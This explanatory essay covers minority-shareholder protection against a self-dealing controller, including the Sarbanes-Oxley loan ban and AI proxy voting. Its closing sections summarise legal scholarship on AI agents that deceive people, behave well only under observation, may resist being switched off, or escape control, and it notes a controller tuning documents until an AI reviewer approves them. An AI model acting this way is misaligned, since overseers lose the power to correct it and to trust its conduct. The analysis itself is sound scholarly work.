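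When a court puts the burden of proof on the controller, as Delaware's does under entire fairness, doubt about a deal's fairness favors the minority shareholders. If the judge cannot tell what the trucks are worth, James loses. The rule fails if James can make a bad deal look convincing, which is more likely the more capable he is. It also protects the minority only if someone discovers the deal and sues.

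A flat ban on deals between Buyer and James's other companies makes the value of the trucks irrelevant, though someone still has to find out that Seller belongs to James. The owners lose good deals, as they would if they voted down every offer, but under a ban they cannot make an exception for a good one.

A rule requiring equal payouts is even easier to check. If James has Buyer pay a $3 million dividend, every share receives 30 cents and the minority gets $1.2 million. However, the rule does not require him to declare a dividend, and it does not cover money that Buyer pays for trucks. It protects owners only if other rules address both problems.

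The right to leave at a set price changes what James gains from the deal. Suppose the trucks are worth $7 million to anyone, so the deal moves $3 million from Buyer to Seller. James receives $2.7 million through Seller. If no shareholder leaves, he loses $1.8 million through Buyer and comes out $900,000 ahead. If the whole minority sells its shares back to Buyer at $10, Buyer pays out $40 million, and James alone owns a company worth $57 million. His stake in Buyer has fallen by $3 million and he has received only $2.7 million through Seller, so he is $300,000 worse off than if he had done nothing.

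If a fraction *f* of the minority leaves, James loses 18 / (10 − 4*f*) million dollars through Buyer. The deal stops being profitable for him when about 83% of the minority leaves. To decide whether to leave, each owner only has to compare $10 with the current market price. But Buyer must find up to $40 million in cash, and a cap like Russia's would remove most of the deterrent. James can also wait until the set price is out of date. If Buyer's shares are worth $14, he can take almost $4 a share before anyone has a reason to leave at $10.

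### The American ban on loans to executives

In 2002, after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, the United States banned one kind of insider deal outright. Section 402 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act prohibits public companies from making personal loans to their directors and executive officers. According to the magazine CFO, the ban was among the act's most popular elements, partly because Dennis Kozlowski, the head of the conglomerate Tyco, had allegedly "borrowed" $242 million from the company for yachts, art and apartments.

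Company loans to executives had been common. *Executive Compensation Following the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* cites a study that found that 412 of the Fortune 1,000 companies lent to certain executives in the 1990s, up from 225 in the 1980s.

Suppose Buyer lends James, who sits on its board, $10 million at 2% when a bank would charge 8%. The lower rate saves him $600,000 a year, and he may never repay the loan. Because of the ban on loans to directors, an objector has to show only that the loan exists, rather than estimate what a bank would have charged and how likely James is to repay.

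Defining a loan was harder. The ban covers personal loans that a company extends, renews or arranges "directly or indirectly", with exceptions for some home improvement and consumer credit. Within weeks, lawyers were asking whether it also covered ordinary benefits. *The Sarbanes-Oxley Loan Ban* (Stoffer 2002) discusses loans from retirement plans, life insurance whose cost the company and executive split, and "cashless" option exercises, in which an executive gets shares without first putting up the money. *A Small Question in the Big Statute* raises the possibility that companies could no longer advance executives' legal costs. Companies lobbied for exemptions, and, as Mondaq reports, Senators Susan Collins and Carl Levin urged the SEC not to weaken the ban.

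Some questions concerned arrangements that came closer to getting around the ban. GlobalCapital's *Does Sarbanes-Oxley Affect Monetization Transactions?* considers whether an investment bank that works for a company may sell its executives swaps and collars, contracts that let them raise money on their shares or limit their losses without selling. In 2013 the firm RingsEnd asked about a program that let directors and executives obtain credit using shares their company had granted them. The SEC's staff issued a no-action letter, which normally means they will not recommend enforcement. The letter ended what Posner, in *Common Sense Comes to SOX 402?*, calls a decade of forbearance on the subject.

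There is little evidence of outright evasion. Compliance Week reported that executives at the utility Dominion Resources had exercised options to repay loans that the act did not let them extend, which suggests that the ban worked. It also reported that a shareholder research firm had accused another company of skirting the ban. An accusation is weak evidence, and companies that ask regulators for permission are not the most likely to evade the ban, so these cases cannot show how often companies still make disguised loans to insiders.

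The ban can also be avoided openly. It does not cover a controller who holds no office, and a loan from Buyer to Seller may not count as a personal loan. Buyer could also pay James another $600,000 in salary. The minority would still gain, because salary is easier to see than a below-market interest rate.

### Clear rules and broad standards

The usual objection to clear rules is that an able controller will design around them. How much a ban restrains him depends on his next-best method of taking money. Suppose taking a dollar through a cheap loan costs him 5 cents in fees and risk. If his best alternative is extra salary, which costs 40 cents in tax and bad publicity, banning the loan makes taking money eight times as expensive. If he can do the same with a swap for 7 cents, the ban adds only 2 cents. A more capable controller knows more methods, so each ban restrains him less.

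Legislators can respond by writing rules broadly, as Congress did with "directly or indirectly". But broad wording makes it harder to know what a rule prohibits, even for honest companies. CFO reported that nobody knew exactly how to interpret the loan ban and that it might prohibit legitimate loans.

Rule writers must foresee a scheme, but a judge applying a standard such as the duty of loyalty only needs to understand one that has already happened, with help from both sides' experts. This is a good argument for standards as long as the controller is not far more capable than the judge. If she cannot follow the deal at all, her ruling will depend on who argues better, which is likely to be the controller.

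Putting the burden of proof on the controller helps, provided the judge treats an explanation she cannot follow as no explanation. In effect, this creates a clear rule within the standard, under which the controller may do only deals he can justify with evidence the court can check, such as bids from other dealers. Buyer would lose some good deals that are too complicated to explain.

The case for rules therefore gets stronger the more capable the controller is relative to the judge, but only for rules that ban a whole class of deals. A ban on all trade between James's companies leaves him fewer alternatives than a ban on loans. This conclusion comes from reasoning, because nobody has tested how well rules and standards work against controllers of different ability.

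### Borrowed expertise

Owners who cannot judge a deal can rely on the judgment of people who can, but few small owners vote. According to ECGI's *Retail Shareholder Participation in the Proxy Process*, which covers almost every American shareholder meeting from 2015 to 2017, individual investors owned 26% of the average company's shares and voted 32% of those, while shareholders as a whole voted 80% of their shares. Individuals therefore cast only about a tenth of the votes.

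Turnout does not seem to have improved. Broadridge's *Dear Board* puts it at 29.6% of individuals' shares in 2023. The Optimizer's *Retail Influence on the Rise*, a less careful source, reports 28% at many large companies in 2025, with brokers casting most of those votes on routine items. If that is right, even fewer individuals would vote on James's trucks.

Many people own shares through funds, which vote the shares on their behalf. Some fund managers now let their investors choose a voting policy, usually one written by a proxy adviser. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (Fulay, Demir and colleagues, 2025) reports that 2% of eligible investors opted in to a pilot program at Vanguard.

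Large funds have begun to replace proxy advisers with AI. In January 2026 JPMorgan's asset management arm told staff that it would stop using outside advisers for American votes. An internal AI platform, Proxy IQ, will instead analyze data from more than 3,000 annual meetings and make recommendations to portfolio managers (Braswell 2026, *New Year, New Proxy Voting Landscape*). According to Banking Dive, JPMorgan called itself the first major investment firm to drop proxy advisers entirely, and its chief executive had complained of their "undue influence".

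None of this shows whether Proxy IQ is better than proxy advisers at spotting an unfair deal. A bank that uses an in-house tool still has a conflict of interest if it wants business from the companies whose shares it votes.

The closest test of AI advice concerns picking shares rather than voting. *Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk, 2026), a working paper from Spain's securities regulator, tested stock recommendations from ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity. The models made recurring errors, including financial misconceptions and outdated or invented information, though newer models may make fewer. With guidance and supervision, the tested models could beat the market. They also forecast better when they worked from official filings, which suggests that disclosure rules matter even if no human shareholder reads the documents.

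Fulay and colleagues propose giving each fund investor an AI representative. It would learn the investor's views from questionnaires or interviews and estimate the chance that she would support a proposal. The fund would average these estimates, weighting each by the investor's stake. If one investor with 60% of the fund has a 20% chance of supporting a deal and another with 40% has an 80% chance, estimated support is 44%. In time, a representative might predict how an investor would vote if she had studied the question. The researchers have not tested the system on shareholder votes, and they warn that it might represent some groups less accurately and make investors even less attentive.

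Their plan is best suited to votes on which investors want different things, such as climate policy. In the truck deal, minority shareholders all want a fair price and lack only the knowledge to recognize one, so a perfect model of their preferences would not help unless it also included knowledge about trucks.

Whether AI representatives are incorruptible, as Fulay and colleagues describe them, depends on who runs them. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) points out that AI systems on corporate platforms routinely add the platform's own instructions to the user's, which can divide the system's loyalty. A shareholder may therefore be no better able to judge her AI adviser than she was to judge a human one.

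Funds that share a tool can also share its mistakes. If 25 funds of equal size each judge the trucks independently and are right 60% of the time, a majority of them will be right about 85% of the time. If all 25 rely on one tool that is right 60% of the time, the majority will also be right only 60% of the time. James could also test his documents on that tool and rewrite them until it approved them. This scenario is hypothetical.

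### When the agent is an AI system

Some legal scholars compare AI agents, software that can plan and carry out tasks with little supervision, to the people who run companies. Weitzel argues in *AI Governance as Corporate Governance* that company law has been used for a century to align parties with different goals, abilities and information, and that AI governance should borrow from it. This literature contains arguments and analogies but no evidence that any legal protection would restrain a highly capable AI system.

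Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, describes a user who tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website. The user has not said which methods are off limits and cannot list them all. Kolt argues for an overarching duty of loyalty, which would fill the gaps as it does for human agents. He also suggests presuming that an AI agent is disloyal unless it can explain how its actions serve the user. This resembles putting the burden of proof on James and has the same weakness, because someone has to be able to check the explanation. Kolt notes that finding out what an AI system "knows", and whether it reports that knowledge accurately, is an unsolved scientific problem.

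He doubts that the usual remedies for disloyal agents will carry over:

- **Incentives.** A fine deters James because he wants money. An AI agent may not care about money, and designing it to do so could create the conflict of interest the law is trying to prevent.
- **Monitoring.** People would have to supervise systems that are faster than they are and that developers designed to outperform them. Other AI systems could help, but they might have the same faults.
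- **Enforcement.** Switching an agent off may be costly once a business depends on it, and a capable agent might resist.

Kolt also gives reasons to think the comparison with James is too gloomy. Many failures of AI agents come from incompetence rather than disloyalty, and developers can make an agent keep detailed records of what it does, whereas they cannot record a human controller's thoughts.

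In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues point out that the law is designed to prevent corporate wrongdoing as well as to make companies pay for harm afterwards. States grant charters only for lawful purposes, courts can dissolve companies that repeatedly break the law, directors who knowingly cause a violation breach their duties, and regulators can bar offenders from office. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that the law should similarly require developers to build AI agents that refuse illegal orders, at least where the stakes are high.

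O'Keefe and colleagues contrast two attitudes to law. The "bad man" described by the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes obeys only when the expected penalty exceeds the gain, which is how James behaves throughout the truck deal. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart described people who accept a rule and use it to guide their own conduct. O'Keefe and colleagues think AI agents could be built to act like Hart's people, whatever the agents' mental states, because current systems can already read and reason about laws written in ordinary language. Such an agent would not look for loopholes, so a broad standard could restrain it even if no judge could follow all its decisions.

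It is hard to know whether an agent really has this disposition. Kolt cites research in which AI systems deceived people, so good behavior under observation may not be enough to show it. The less capable party would again have to judge the more capable one, this time on its character.

Another objection is that company law has always worked through people. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that the law regulates companies by regulating the people who act for them, and they want to impose duties on AI agents directly. In an abstract posted on Marginal Revolution under the title *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan observes that for two thousand years every nonhuman legal person, from the Roman *universitas* to the modern corporation, has had human officeholders whom the law could find, question, prosecute and replace. An AI agent may have no identifiable human in that role. *How to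 Count AIs* (2026) proposes a partial answer, a company-like entity run by AI agents. An initial "keyholder" decides which other agents may manage it.

According to Board Agenda's *Avoiding AI catastrophe is beyond corporate governance* (2023), the law professor Roberto Tallarita thinks good governance can help during a transition, but that if AI became uncontrollable, it would be too late for a board to "pull the plug". If such a system controlled a company, no one could enforce the law against it, so company law's protections would not work.
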